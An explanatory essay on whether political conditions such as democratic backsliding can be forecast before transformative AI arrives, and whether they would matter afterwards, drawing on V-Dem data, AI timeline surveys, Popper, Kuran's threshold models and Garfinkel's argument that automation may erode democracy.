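# Forecasting political change before the singularity, and what authoritarian drift would mean for the world after it

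## The two questions and the terms they rest on

The singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and technology changes too fast for past experience to guide prediction. People who take the idea seriously disagree about whether anyone can forecast the social and political conditions in which it would begin, such as whether the leading states will still be democracies after years of climate damage and economic strain. They also disagree about how much those conditions would determine what happens afterwards.

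What each answer implies depends on the other. If political conditions wash out, meaning that their effects eventually fade until they no longer matter, a world that entered the singularity under authoritarian rule would end up much the same as one that entered it as a democracy. A political forecast would then matter mainly to the people living through those years. If the conditions last, perhaps because whoever holds power at the time can keep it permanently, a good forecast would be very useful. If they last but nobody can forecast them, the sensible plans are those that work tolerably well under many kinds of government. A safety proposal that needs an honest legislature and a free press would be risky, because it might have neither. There are also intermediate positions. For example, someone may be able to forecast the direction of a political change but not its date.

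"Singularity" is loosely defined and hard to date, so forecasters usually ask about a more modest milestone, transformative AI. This is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because the definition concerns effects, the AI need not be conscious or better than people at everything. The transition is the period when people build transformative AI and it takes over most economic and military work. A singularity could follow the transition or, if progress is fast enough, coincide with it. Either way, the political conditions at issue are mostly those at the start of the transition and during it, while existing governments still have a lot of influence over the outcome.

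### Backsliding and autocratization

In democratic backsliding, an elected government weakens elections, courts, media or civil liberties step by step. Autocratization is a wider term that covers any substantial movement away from democracy, whether it starts in a democracy or an autocracy. Much of the data on both comes from the V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. The institute's annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), uses "backsliding" for any autocratization that starts in a democracy, and "breakdown" for backsliding that ends in autocracy.

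Mexico is a useful example because its governments came to office through elections rather than a coup. Nord and colleagues nevertheless list them among the worst offenders of the last decade for trying to censor the media. On June 1, 2025, the country held its first judicial election. A judge who needs votes may come to depend on the party that can deliver them, and such a judge is a weaker check on that party's president, though defenders of electing judges would say it makes the country more democratic. V-Dem now classes Mexico as an electoral autocracy, but one so close to the line that it may still be a democracy.

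### How V-Dem scores a country

V-Dem's dataset covers more than 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025. Over 4,200 scholars and country experts have contributed to it. Some attributes, such as who has the legal right to vote, are matters of record, while others, such as how hard a government tries to censor the press, require judgement. For those that require judgement, V-Dem asks several experts on each country, usually five or more, to give a rating, on a scale from 0 to 4 for most questions.

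Experts differ in strictness, so one coder's 2 may be another's 3. V-Dem therefore combines their ratings with a Bayesian item response model instead of simply averaging them. Exam designers use the same kind of model to separate a question's difficulty from a pupil's ability. The model treats the true level of censorship as a hidden quantity and each rating as a noisy sign of it, and it estimates how strict and how consistent each expert is. Experts who rate more than one country, and invented cases that many experts rate, provide the overlap needed to put the coders of Denmark and Nicaragua on one scale. The result is a best estimate with an uncertainty interval. The model corrects for the quirks of individual coders, but it has much more trouble correcting for a mood they all share, and critics of expert coding focus on this weakness.

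The Liberal Democracy Index, the score behind most of V-Dem's headline figures, has two parts. The Electoral Democracy Index, *E*, covers the quality of elections, individual rights, and freedom of expression, media and association. The Liberal Component Index, *L*, covers checks on the executive, civil liberties, the rule of law, and the independence of the legislature and the courts. Both run from 0 to 1, and V-Dem combines them as follows:

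$$\text{LDI} = 0.25\,E^{1.585} + 0.25\,L + 0.5\,E^{1.585}\,L$$

Because the formula's last term is a product, good elections and strong courts each add less to the score when the other is weak. An invented country with *E* at 0.8 and *L* at 0.9 has an index of about 0.72. If its legislature and courts weaken until *L* is 0.6 while its elections stay the same, the index drops to about 0.54. A large fall in the index therefore does not imply that anyone has tampered with a vote.

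V-Dem data also feed a sorting of countries into four regime types:

- In a closed autocracy there are no multiparty elections for the executive.
- In an electoral autocracy such elections take place, but without enough freedom of expression, freedom of association or fairness to make them a real contest.
- In an electoral democracy the elections are free and fair, and suffrage and the basic freedoms are satisfactory.
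- A liberal democracy has all of that, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, protection of civil liberties, and equality before the law.

Sorting countries into types discards information, and a country near a boundary can change type when its score barely moves. V-Dem places such countries, including Mexico, in a "grey zone". They make the totals uncertain. Nord and colleagues' best count for 2025 is 87 democracies, with a possible range of 74 to 95.

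V-Dem has a separate rule for change over time. It records an episode of autocratization when yearly falls of more than 0.01 on the Electoral Democracy Index add up to more than 0.1. The rule screens out noise, but a country may be several years into a decline before the total crosses the threshold. V-Dem then backdates the start of the episode, so counts for the most recent years can rise later. A country can also leave the list of autocratizers because it has settled into stable autocracy, as Russia and Türkiye did.

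### When transformative AI might arrive

Hardly anyone forecasts transformative AI in exactly the sense given above. Forecasters predict milestones on the way to it, and their dates differ partly because they use different milestones.

The shortest estimates based on a detailed model come from the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for this milestone (the date by which he thinks it is as likely as not to arrive) from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the group reported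 only slightly earlier dates but more confidence in them, because extrapolations from three quantities now roughly agreed: the length of coding task that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up engineers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. This agreement is some evidence for the dates, but weaker than it seems, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three extrapolations and conceded that their existing views may have influenced those choices. A third member, Brendan Halstead, thought the model overconfident and put the chance of reaching the milestone at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

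In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecast dates much earlier. The forecasters all now say that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. This means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The group also puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

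The jump came mainly from a single investigation. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They concluded that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise them), mostly because AI was helping to do the research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how well the evidence supports the conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much. The public evidence is weak support for moving a forecast by years, even if the people who saw the full data are right.

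Others have moved in the same direction, but by less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless there is a slowdown. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI at the human level in all areas) in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten years away. He has also admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments pay attention, which is a reason to discount it a little.

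Larger panels give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record on geopolitical questions). The survey set a high bar for AGI, requiring a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

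People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though this is rough because both are medians from a panel. The chance would reach 50% in the later 2050s.

Another question on the same survey, about AI's effect on society by 2040, is closer to transformative AI. On a ten-level scale, the experts gave an average of 35% to a "technology of the century", such as electricity, 24% to a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and 11% to the top level, comparable to the rise of humans. Their chance of transformative AI by 2040 is about 35% if the Industrial Revolution belongs with agriculture on that scale and about 70% if it belongs with electricity, which is a matter of judgment.

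The panel's forecast may deserve less weight because the panel answered before METR's investigation and because forecasters like its members have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. However, 18 months of benchmark results may be a poor guide to the whole economy. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. He finds that the length of real tasks AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October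 than the short forecasts imply. This is the best evidence for slower progress, but it lacks comparable figures from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

The working range is therefore 2027 to beyond 2050. The early dates are for the automation of AI research, which would be closer to the start of the transition than to its end, because factories and armies take time to change even when the software is ready. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts by five groups of experts and found no group especially reliable, though all of them had moved their dates earlier.

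### What the length of the window changes

If the transition starts within about three years, forecasting its politics depends largely on knowing who holds office now. Americans elected a president in 2024 and a Congress in November 2026, and the next president takes office in January 2029. If an American laboratory built a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, that president and Congress would be in office. The remaining uncertainties are how a fairly small number of office-holders will behave and who will win the next election or two.

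By 2050 Americans will have voted in six more presidential elections, and someone who is 18 today will be 42. Few of today's leaders will still be in power. The climate will have had time to change, and so will what people do for a living and whether governments depend on their work and taxes. These things change too little in three years to explain much of what happens in that time, but over thirty years they may matter more than any particular politician.

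A forecast of no change in the number of democracies would have been much more accurate over the past decade than over the past half-century. V-Dem counted 95 democracies in 2016 and 87 in 2025, so a 2016 forecast of no change would have been off by eight. The same forecast made in 1975, when there were 36, would have been off by 51. Individual countries are less stable than the total, even over short periods. Nord and colleagues note that democracy declined as much in the United States in 2025 alone as it typically has over about a decade in countries that recently became more autocratic.

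Small yearly risks also add up. Imagine a democracy with a 2% chance of breaking down in any given year (an invented rate, and one that ignores recovery). Over three years the chance of breakdown is about 6%, and over thirty it is about 45%. Since nobody knows the arrival date, a forecast of politics at the transition has to average over the possible dates:

$$P(\text{democracy at the transition}) = \sum_t P(\text{arrival in year } t)\, P(\text{democracy in year } t \mid \text{arrival in year } t)$$

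Someone who thinks the singularity is equally likely to arrive in three years or in thirty would give this imaginary country about a 74% chance of still being a democracy when it arrives. Two people who agree entirely about the country's politics could give very different answers because they disagree about when the singularity will arrive.

AI timelines also depend on politics. Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. Forecasting an actual arrival date therefore requires first forecasting whether a government will intervene, which is a political question.

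## The case that political change cannot be forecast

Some philosophers and social scientists doubt that anyone can forecast politics, at least where the changes that matter most are concerned.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The most general argument comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks the idea that social science can discover laws of historical development and use them to predict the course of history. Popper called this idea historicism and regarded Marxism as an example. Most of the book had appeared as articles in 1944 and 1945, which he conceded in the preface had shown only that historicism was a poor method. By 1957 he thought he could refute it. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, so none can predict the course of history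 either.

Knowledge clearly influences history. Someone trying in 1930 to forecast relations between the great powers in 1960 would have needed to know about nuclear weapons, but physicists did not discover fission until 1938. The claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge rests on logic. To predict a discovery in detail, a forecaster would have to know what it is, and so would already have made it.

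However, Popper's argument only rules out predicting the content of a discovery. People can often predict roughly how fast a field will advance without knowing how. The AI Futures Project does this when it extrapolates the length of coding task that AI can complete. The extrapolation may be wrong, but it involves no contradiction. Popper's conclusion also requires the speed and effects of discovery to be unpredictable, which his logical argument doesn't show.

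Knowledge can also influence history without determining every part of it. Barring something extraordinary, the next American president will take office in January 2029 whatever physicists discover before then. The claim that knowledge drives history is also a generalisation about history, and if Popper assumes it will remain true, he has accepted one modest prediction.

Popper was less sweeping than the bare argument suggests. He accepted that social science could rule out some outcomes, even if it could not narrow the possibilities to one. He accepted that history contains trends, but he insisted that a trend is not a law, because it lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. The number of democracies, for example, rose by about 1.4 a year between 1975 and 2016. Someone who treated that trend as a law in 2016 would have expected about 108 democracies in 2025, about 20 more than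 V-Dem counted.

Popper's argument does not rule out conditional forecasts either. A forecaster can say that censorship will probably increase if the governing party takes control of the courts, without knowing whether the party will manage it. An article on Mises Wire, a libertarian economics site, mentions a similar defence of Marx, that he described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. If so, Popper was wrong to count Marxism as historicism. The article sets this defence aside to examine Popper's argument on its own terms, but the defence works well for most political forecasting today, which uses probabilities and conditions.

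Popper's argument does exclude detailed prediction of a period in which people learn a great deal that is new. This is a minor obstacle to forecasting the politics of 2027, a larger one for 2050, and the largest for the transition itself, when knowledge would presumably grow faster than it ever has.

### Why revolutions surprise everyone

Popper leaves room for forecasts a year or two ahead, but the economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, gave a reason to doubt some of those too. He began with three revolutions that surprised even the people with the best information and the most to lose. On the eve of the French Revolution, Louis XVI believed the middle class was his strongest base of support. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in Switzerland that revolution would come to Russia only after men of his age were dead. Three days before the Romanov dynasty fell, the British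 ambassador reported, "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious". In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. As late as the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against the Shah, was privately telling close associates that the Shah would survive.

Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a political preference that differs from the one a person really holds. People who dislike their government tend to do this while the opposition looks weak. In Kuran's model, a person with private preference *x* picks the public position *y* that gives the highest value of

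$$V(y \mid x) = R(y) + N(y \mid x)$$

*R* is the reputation a person gains from publicly taking a side, which grows with that side's support. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as the person's public position moves away from their private one. The formula leaves out whether a revolution would make the country better, because one more supporter hardly affects whether it succeeds. Each person therefore has a threshold, the amount of open opposition at which joining in becomes better for them than keeping quiet. Thresholds range from low among people who hate the regime to high among its keenest supporters.

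In a hypothetical society of ten people, each person joins a protest only once a certain number of others are already protesting. That number is the person's threshold.

| Case | Thresholds | Average | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 4.7 | 1 |
| One threshold falls from 2 to 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 4.6 | 9 |
| Six people become much angrier | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 10 | 2.6 | 1 |

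In the starting case, the person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, because nobody else will join a single protester. Suppose that one of the two people with a threshold of 2 has a bad week and will now join after seeing only one protester. There are then two protesters, so the other person with a threshold of 2 joins. That makes three, which brings in the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until nine people are protesting. The last person doesn't join, because they would need to see ten others protesting.

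In the angrier society, six people have become much readier to protest and the average threshold has almost halved, but there is still only one protester because nobody is willing to be second. A forecaster with a perfect survey of average discontent would wrongly rank this society as the most likely to revolt. Discontent can be just as misleading in real societies. Kuran cites work by Snyder and Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960.

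In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described 100 people whose thresholds, the number of others who must join in before they will, ran from 0 to 99. All of them join in. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by a second person with a threshold of 2, only the person with a threshold of 0 joins. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general rule that a protest spreads to all *N* members of a group only if, for every whole number *L* from 0 to *N* − 1, more than *L* people have thresholds of *L* or below. Granovetter's altered group fails at *L* = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or below.

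Kuran's own model uses shares of the population weighted by influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. In one of his examples, expected support for the opposition would have to jump above 50% before a revolution could sustain itself. Discontent and a change in the rewards for joining, perhaps because a foreign backer has funded the opposition, could lower that threshold to 20%. Open opposition is zero in both situations, so counting demonstrators would not reveal that the government is in far more danger in the second.

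The model also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once it is safe to complain, people reveal grievances they had hidden for years, which gives historians plenty of material to explain the revolution with. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that the French Revolution had surprised the world and also that chance had played no part in it. Kuran thinks historians have regularly overestimated what people at the time could have known.

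He later applied the same idea to Eastern Europe in 1989. He argued in *Now out of Never* that East Europeans had misled everyone, themselves included, about whether an uprising could succeed, because they hid their hostility to communist rule. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann also used threshold models to explain 1989. Slee (2012) notes in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* that both scholars stressed how little people in an authoritarian state know about what others believe.

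The argument is weaker for democracies, because Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, and a country with honest elections holds secret ballots regularly. Hidden preferences can still matter in smaller groups, such as legislators who privately think their leader has gone too far but may each wait for others to say so first. But an elected government that weakens the courts over several years usually does so in public view. The collapse of an autocracy should therefore be harder to foresee than the decline of a democracy, and a country's politics should become harder to forecast as the country becomes less free.

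Kuran's choice of cases is also a problem, because he deliberately studied only revolutions that nobody anticipated. He accepted that other conflicts, such as long civil wars, develop in the open. His cases therefore can't show how often politics surprises people. They also don't rule out good forecasts about groups of countries. A forecaster could use a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. If 50 regimes each have a 2% chance of falling in a given year, about one will fall in a typical year. Each fall may come as a surprise, but the forecast for the whole group can still be accurate. Base rates are less useful when the question is about the one or two countries that build transformative AI first, because errors don't average out across so few countries.

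Macy and Evtushenko offer a more technical reply. In Granovetter's model people follow their thresholds exactly, and someone with a threshold of 2 will wait forever for a second protester. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this with a probability of protesting at each step:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m(T - L)}}$$

*T* is the person's threshold and *L* is the level of participation a moment earlier, both as percentages of the group. *m* controls how strictly people follow their thresholds. At *m* = 0.2, they act against them about 3% of the time on average. In the ten-person starting case, the two people with a threshold of 2 would each have about a 12% chance of joining the lone protester in any round, so someone will probably do so before long, although a protester may go home.

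In the simulations, this randomness removed most of the unpredictability in the group's behavior. A protest no longer depended on whether one particular person happened to be present, so the outcome depended more on how strongly people wanted to act.

This is a good reply to the worry about tiny differences in thresholds, but it doesn't solve the problem of hidden preferences. A forecaster still has to find out how strongly people want to act, and people under a repressive government have good reasons to lie about that. Random behaviour also leaves the date of an uprising to chance, and Macy and Evtushenko suggest that it may explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. A forecaster may be able to know that a regime is fragile without knowing whether it will fall this year or in ten years, which is a serious limitation for a transition that may last only a few years.

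### The prediction horizon

Kuran argues that one type of event is hard to foresee at any time. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that almost everything would become hard to foresee once technology produced intelligence greater than ours. He expected this to happen and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It could then create still more intelligent successors in even less time.

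Vinge supported this mainly with an analogy to evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds able to run such experiments much faster still would make a world as different from our past as we are from other animals. At that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science fiction writers had noticed this first. They had once set galactic empires millions of years in the future, but now their most careful extrapolations soon led to something they could not imagine.

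This is a weak reason to give up on forecasting politics before the singularity. Vinge himself made forecasts for the years leading up to it. He expected automation to replace jobs at higher and higher levels. He also predicted that governments would fail to stop the technology even if all of them understood the threat and were terrified of it, because a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He may be wrong, but he based this prediction on the incentives of states, which is an ordinary way to forecast politics.

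The horizon is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know which political conditions would lead to a better future. Vinge thought people were free to set the initial conditions for the singularity, but he compared this to starting an avalanche, where the right nudge may not be clear. Knowing that democracies will be in charge at the start is less useful if nobody can tell what difference that will make.

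### A century of change in a decade

A more recent argument is that forecasting becomes difficult earlier and more gradually. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider the possibility that AI will produce at least a century's worth of technological progress in ten years. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill imagined everything from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The atomic bomb, the internet, decolonisation, and the rise and fall of communism would all have happened within a decade. The bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted a little over a day.

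People would not think any faster in this imaginary decade, nor would their institutions work any faster. According to MacAskill, Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother during the real crisis, said that with only 24 hours to decide they would probably have taken much riskier actions. MacAskill also expects companies to start relying on AI quickly and governments to do so more slowly, because of procurement rules, data privacy and doubts about whether it is legitimate to hand political power to machines.

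This matters for base rates because they are rates per year, and it is not obvious whether to count calendar years or years' worth of technological change. The invented democracy with a 2% chance of breaking down in any given year has about an 18% chance of breaking down over ten ordinary years. If political risk comes from technological shocks, and a century's worth of shocks arrives in those ten years, the chance is about 87%. If risk comes from events on the ordinary calendar, such as elections and the ageing of leaders, the chance stays close to 18%. There is little historical evidence for choosing between these numbers, because technological and calendar time have never been so far apart.

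The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. MacAskill says slow physical experiments, regulation and the time needed to build things would hold back some fields much more than others. Mathematics could advance quickly while human trials slowed medicine. A century of such uneven progress would not bring a century's worth of every kind of political shock. But he also thinks the decade could contain several centuries' worth of progress, and in that case even a weak link between technology and political risk could make a large difference.

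MacAskill admits that superforecasters tend not to share his expectation of such rapid change. They usually take what he calls an outside view, and assume that broad trends will continue roughly as they have. He prefers an inside view, which involves working out how the parts of a situation interact, and he thinks it has done better recently on COVID-19, solar power and AI. In early 2020, for example, someone who took exponential growth seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change. He concedes that he kept score only informally, so this is fairly weak evidence, and his examples are not about elections or coups. Because they are also examples of successful forecasting, anyone who accepts them has a reason to distrust simple base rates, but not to think that prediction is hopeless.

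Timing also limits the argument, because technological change would have to speed up before it could disrupt base rates. Base rates should therefore still help predict what kinds of government exist when the transition begins, and become steadily less useful after that. If rapid automation of AI research starts in 2027, there is very little time left to rely on them.

### Temporary upheavals and the Long Reflection

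Even if long-run political trends continue, a short interruption could come at a very bad time. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised this worry in an online exchange in October 2019. It applied especially to the Long Reflection, a proposed period in which humanity delays irreversible choices to work out its values. Dai had once thought that if humanity could coordinate well enough to delay superintelligent AI, it could spend centuries or millennia working out how to build it safely. By then he was less optimistic, because values seemed to him to change more through unstable social dynamics than through steady progress in moral philosophy.

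Dai suspected that people hold many of their values partly because showing those values to others benefits them. When enough people compete to look virtuous in the same way, the competition can become self-reinforcing, and people who privately disagree keep quiet, as in Kuran's model. Dai thought that historical accident largely determines which virtue a movement enforces. One of his examples was that Russia and China adopted communism while extremely poor, and for a time were ahead of the much richer United States in gender and income equality. Marx's theory also failed to predict Russia's adoption of communism, since it implied, as Kuran points out, that communism would come first to the early industrialisers of Europe.

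The other commenter thought that moral change was fairly predictable as societies get richer. Rich societies have adopted policies against slavery, torture and racism and have become more open to gay rights, and the commenter expected them to ban meat from animals once artificial meat is cheap and tasty. The commenter's reply about communism was that Russia in the early twentieth century was rich compared with countries in earlier centuries. This is not convincing, because so were many countries that never became communist. The broader claim about moral change is more convincing. The abolition of slavery has lasted much longer than China's Cultural Revolution, the campaign of 1966 to 1976 in which Mao's young Red Guards humiliated and attacked teachers, officials and others whom they accused of disloyalty. Dai's examples are also few, and he chose them in hindsight. A trend is more credible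 when there is an explanation for it, as in Ben Garfinkel's argument about the economic conditions behind democracy, but a few exceptions don't refute a trend even when there is no explanation.

The other commenter agreed with Dai that another Cultural Revolution was likely enough, and that it could harm the long-run future if it coincided with the move to an AI-based economy. But the commenter thought its details were so hard to predict that long-run trends were a better guide. Dai replied that the trends don't help with this danger, because a movement that held power at the right moment might abandon the delay and build its own values into a superintelligent AI as soon as possible, even at a greater risk of an accident.

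To illustrate his point with invented numbers, suppose that a country has one ten-year upheaval per century and then returns to its long-run trend. A forecaster who ignores the upheavals will be right about 90% of the time. But the transition happens only once, and if its date is unrelated to the upheavals, there is a 10% chance that it will fall during one. The damage from an upheaval would normally fade after ten years, but it might never fade if the people in power can use AI to cause lock-in, after which the range of likely long-run outcomes is much smaller than before. Dai's worry depends heavily on whether they could do this, which is disputed.

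A Long Reflection would make this problem worse, because it would have to survive every upheaval that occurred during it. Suppose it lasts 300 years, with one upheaval per century, and each upheaval has a one in four chance of leading someone to end the delay and build the AI. The chance that at least one of them does is about 58%. Dai added that other technologies developed during the wait might keep an upheaval from fading as earlier ones did.

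Neither of them expected a Long Reflection to happen. Without one, the upheavals have fewer chances to do permanent harm, and the risk in the first example stays at about 10%. That risk would be higher if the transition itself caused an upheaval, which is quite plausible if people live through a century of technological change in ten years.

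## The case that economics and history show the direction

Popper thought that trends last only as long as the conditions behind them. If he was right, someone who can identify those conditions and tell whether they are changing might be able to forecast the direction of political change without knowing its timing. Several scholars have tried to do this for democracy, and they disagree about the direction. Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, thinks democracy will probably become rarer because automation will remove the economic conditions that helped it spread. Modernization theory, the view that economic development brings about democracy or helps it survive, implies that a democracy as rich as the United States is very unlikely to fall.

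### Five thousand years against two hundred

Garfinkel (2021) notes in *Is democracy a fad?* that states first appeared about five thousand years ago, and that for almost all of that time nearly all of them were dictatorships. A few small states, most famously in ancient Greece, had democratic elements, but they tended to lose them as they expanded or came under the influence of larger states. Democracy then became common over about two hundred years, with a major reversal along the way.

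Trends that have lasted two centuries often end. Greek democracy died out after a few centuries. Witch-hunting spread rapidly in Europe in the sixteenth century and had nearly disappeared by the early eighteenth. Christianity and Islam have lasted much longer, so a trend can survive, but Garfinkel thinks two centuries of growth is a poor reason to be confident that it will.

In a footnote he gave about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live under a "proper democracy" in a thousand years than today. He means a state where elections at least indirectly decide who holds the most important offices, much of the population can vote, and officials count the votes more or less accurately and equally. The forecast applies only if individual people still exist in some form, number at least a million and largely govern themselves. It therefore excludes extinction and worlds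 that AI controls, but includes worlds with transformative AI where people still make important political decisions.

A crude rule for guessing how long things last gives a similar number. If today is a random moment in the life of a trend that is *a* years old, the chance of it lasting at least another *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). A 200-year-old trend then has about an 83% chance of ending within a thousand years, but only about 5% within ten. Garfinkel doesn't use this rule, and it is too simple for something like democracy, which can decline without disappearing. But it shows why someone could accept his view of the next millennium and still expect very little to change before a transition that starts in the next few years.

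Some readers objected to Garfinkel's choice of reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with the present one. One commenter distinguished the question of how many past societies were democracies from the question of how many two-century trends kept going. The first question gives a pessimistic forecast for democracy. Garfinkel had answered the second only with examples, and "often" could mean 5% of a very large number of trends. The commenter thought he should stay closer to 50% until someone had compiled a database of such trends. A database would be useful but hard to compile fairly, because historians have probably recorded lasting trends, such as the rise of Christianity, better than ones that soon faded.

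Another commenter brought up hunter-gatherers, who by some accounts made decisions by consensus and resisted anyone who tried to dominate them. Counting them would make autocracy the exception in human history. Someone could exclude them because they had no states, but could equally exclude farming societies and look only at industrialised ones, many of which are democracies.

Garfinkel responded by lowering his estimate to 65%, partly because of points in the comments, and he called the new number mostly made up. The objection is a good one, because counting societies cannot settle the matter. The count depends on which societies are relevantly like future ones, and that depends on why foragers, farmers and factory workers lived under such different governments. Garfinkel had himself pointed out that states and hierarchy tended to follow when people took up farming, which suggests that economic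 change can transform politics, though not always toward freedom.

### Why an elite would share power

Garfinkel's account of the causes of democracy relies on the economists Acemoglu and Robinson. Their paper *Democratization or repression?* (2000) models a country run by a rich elite whose poorer majority threatens to revolt. The elite can repress the majority, give everyone the vote, or try a smaller concession, such as giving the vote only to the middle class.

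*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) explains why an elite facing revolt might offer the poor the vote instead of money. The threat of revolt is often temporary, and the poor know that the elite can stop paying once it passes. Giving them the vote is a more credible promise because it changes who will set taxes in the future.

Smaller concessions can also fail because the poor, when they don't know how strong the elite is, may take them as a sign of weakness and demand more. In such cases the elite has to choose between repression and full democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Argentina's landed elite, facing unrest in 1912, moved straight to full democracy instead of admitting only the middle class.

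To compare the two, set the average income at 1. A democratic government taxes all income at a rate τ, shares the proceeds equally, and wastes an amount *C*(τ) in the process. A person with income *h* then gains or loses

$$\Delta(h) = \tau(1 - h) - C(\tau)$$

People with below-average incomes can gain from some taxation, while the rich always lose. Since most voters are poor, they raise the tax until the extra waste it causes cancels out their extra gain. An elite that can repress at a cost of *m* per rich person will accept democracy if each rich person would lose less than *m* to taxes, and will otherwise repress.

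Suppose that 10% of people are rich and that the waste is τ²/2. The inputs in this example are invented, but the tax rates and losses are calculated from them using the model. In this example, automation moves income from workers to the people who own the machines. It also makes repression cheaper, because machines can replace police, soldiers and striking workers.

| | Before automation | After automation |
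|---|---|---|
| Income of an ordinary person | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Income of a rich person | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| Tax rate the voters choose | 40% | 80% |
| Cost of democracy to a rich person | 1.52 | 6.08 |
| Cost of repression to a rich person | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Cheaper choice for the elite | Democracy | Repression |

Either effect alone would be enough to make repression cheaper than democracy for the elite. If only repression became cheaper, democracy would cost the elite 1.52 and repression 0.5. If only incomes changed, the costs would be 6.08 and 2. So in this model, a country that prevented a rise in inequality could still lose its democracy if it automated its police and army.

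Garfinkel describes the same change in words. Industrial employers came to need educated workers, which made public schooling worth paying for, and governments relied on mass armies. Factories are harder to seize and divide than land, and a manufacturer can threaten to build the next one abroad. If machines do all the work, strikes and resistance to conscription become useless, and automated policing could make revolts far less frightening to governments. The public's education and freedom would no longer affect economic growth, while people living on welfare payments might demand much more redistribution.

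One commenter doubted that automation would destroy the value of labour, since developers may prefer to build many narrow systems rather than one that can do everything. Garfinkel replied that narrow systems would be enough if together they covered all the work. He imagined an economy that produces only cheese and bread, which people like to eat together. If only cheese production is automated, cheese becomes cheap, people want more bread, and bakers do well. Once bread production is automated too, workers have no other jobs to move to. The example explains how automation could raise wages for two centuries, and why that history doesn't show that wages will keep rising.

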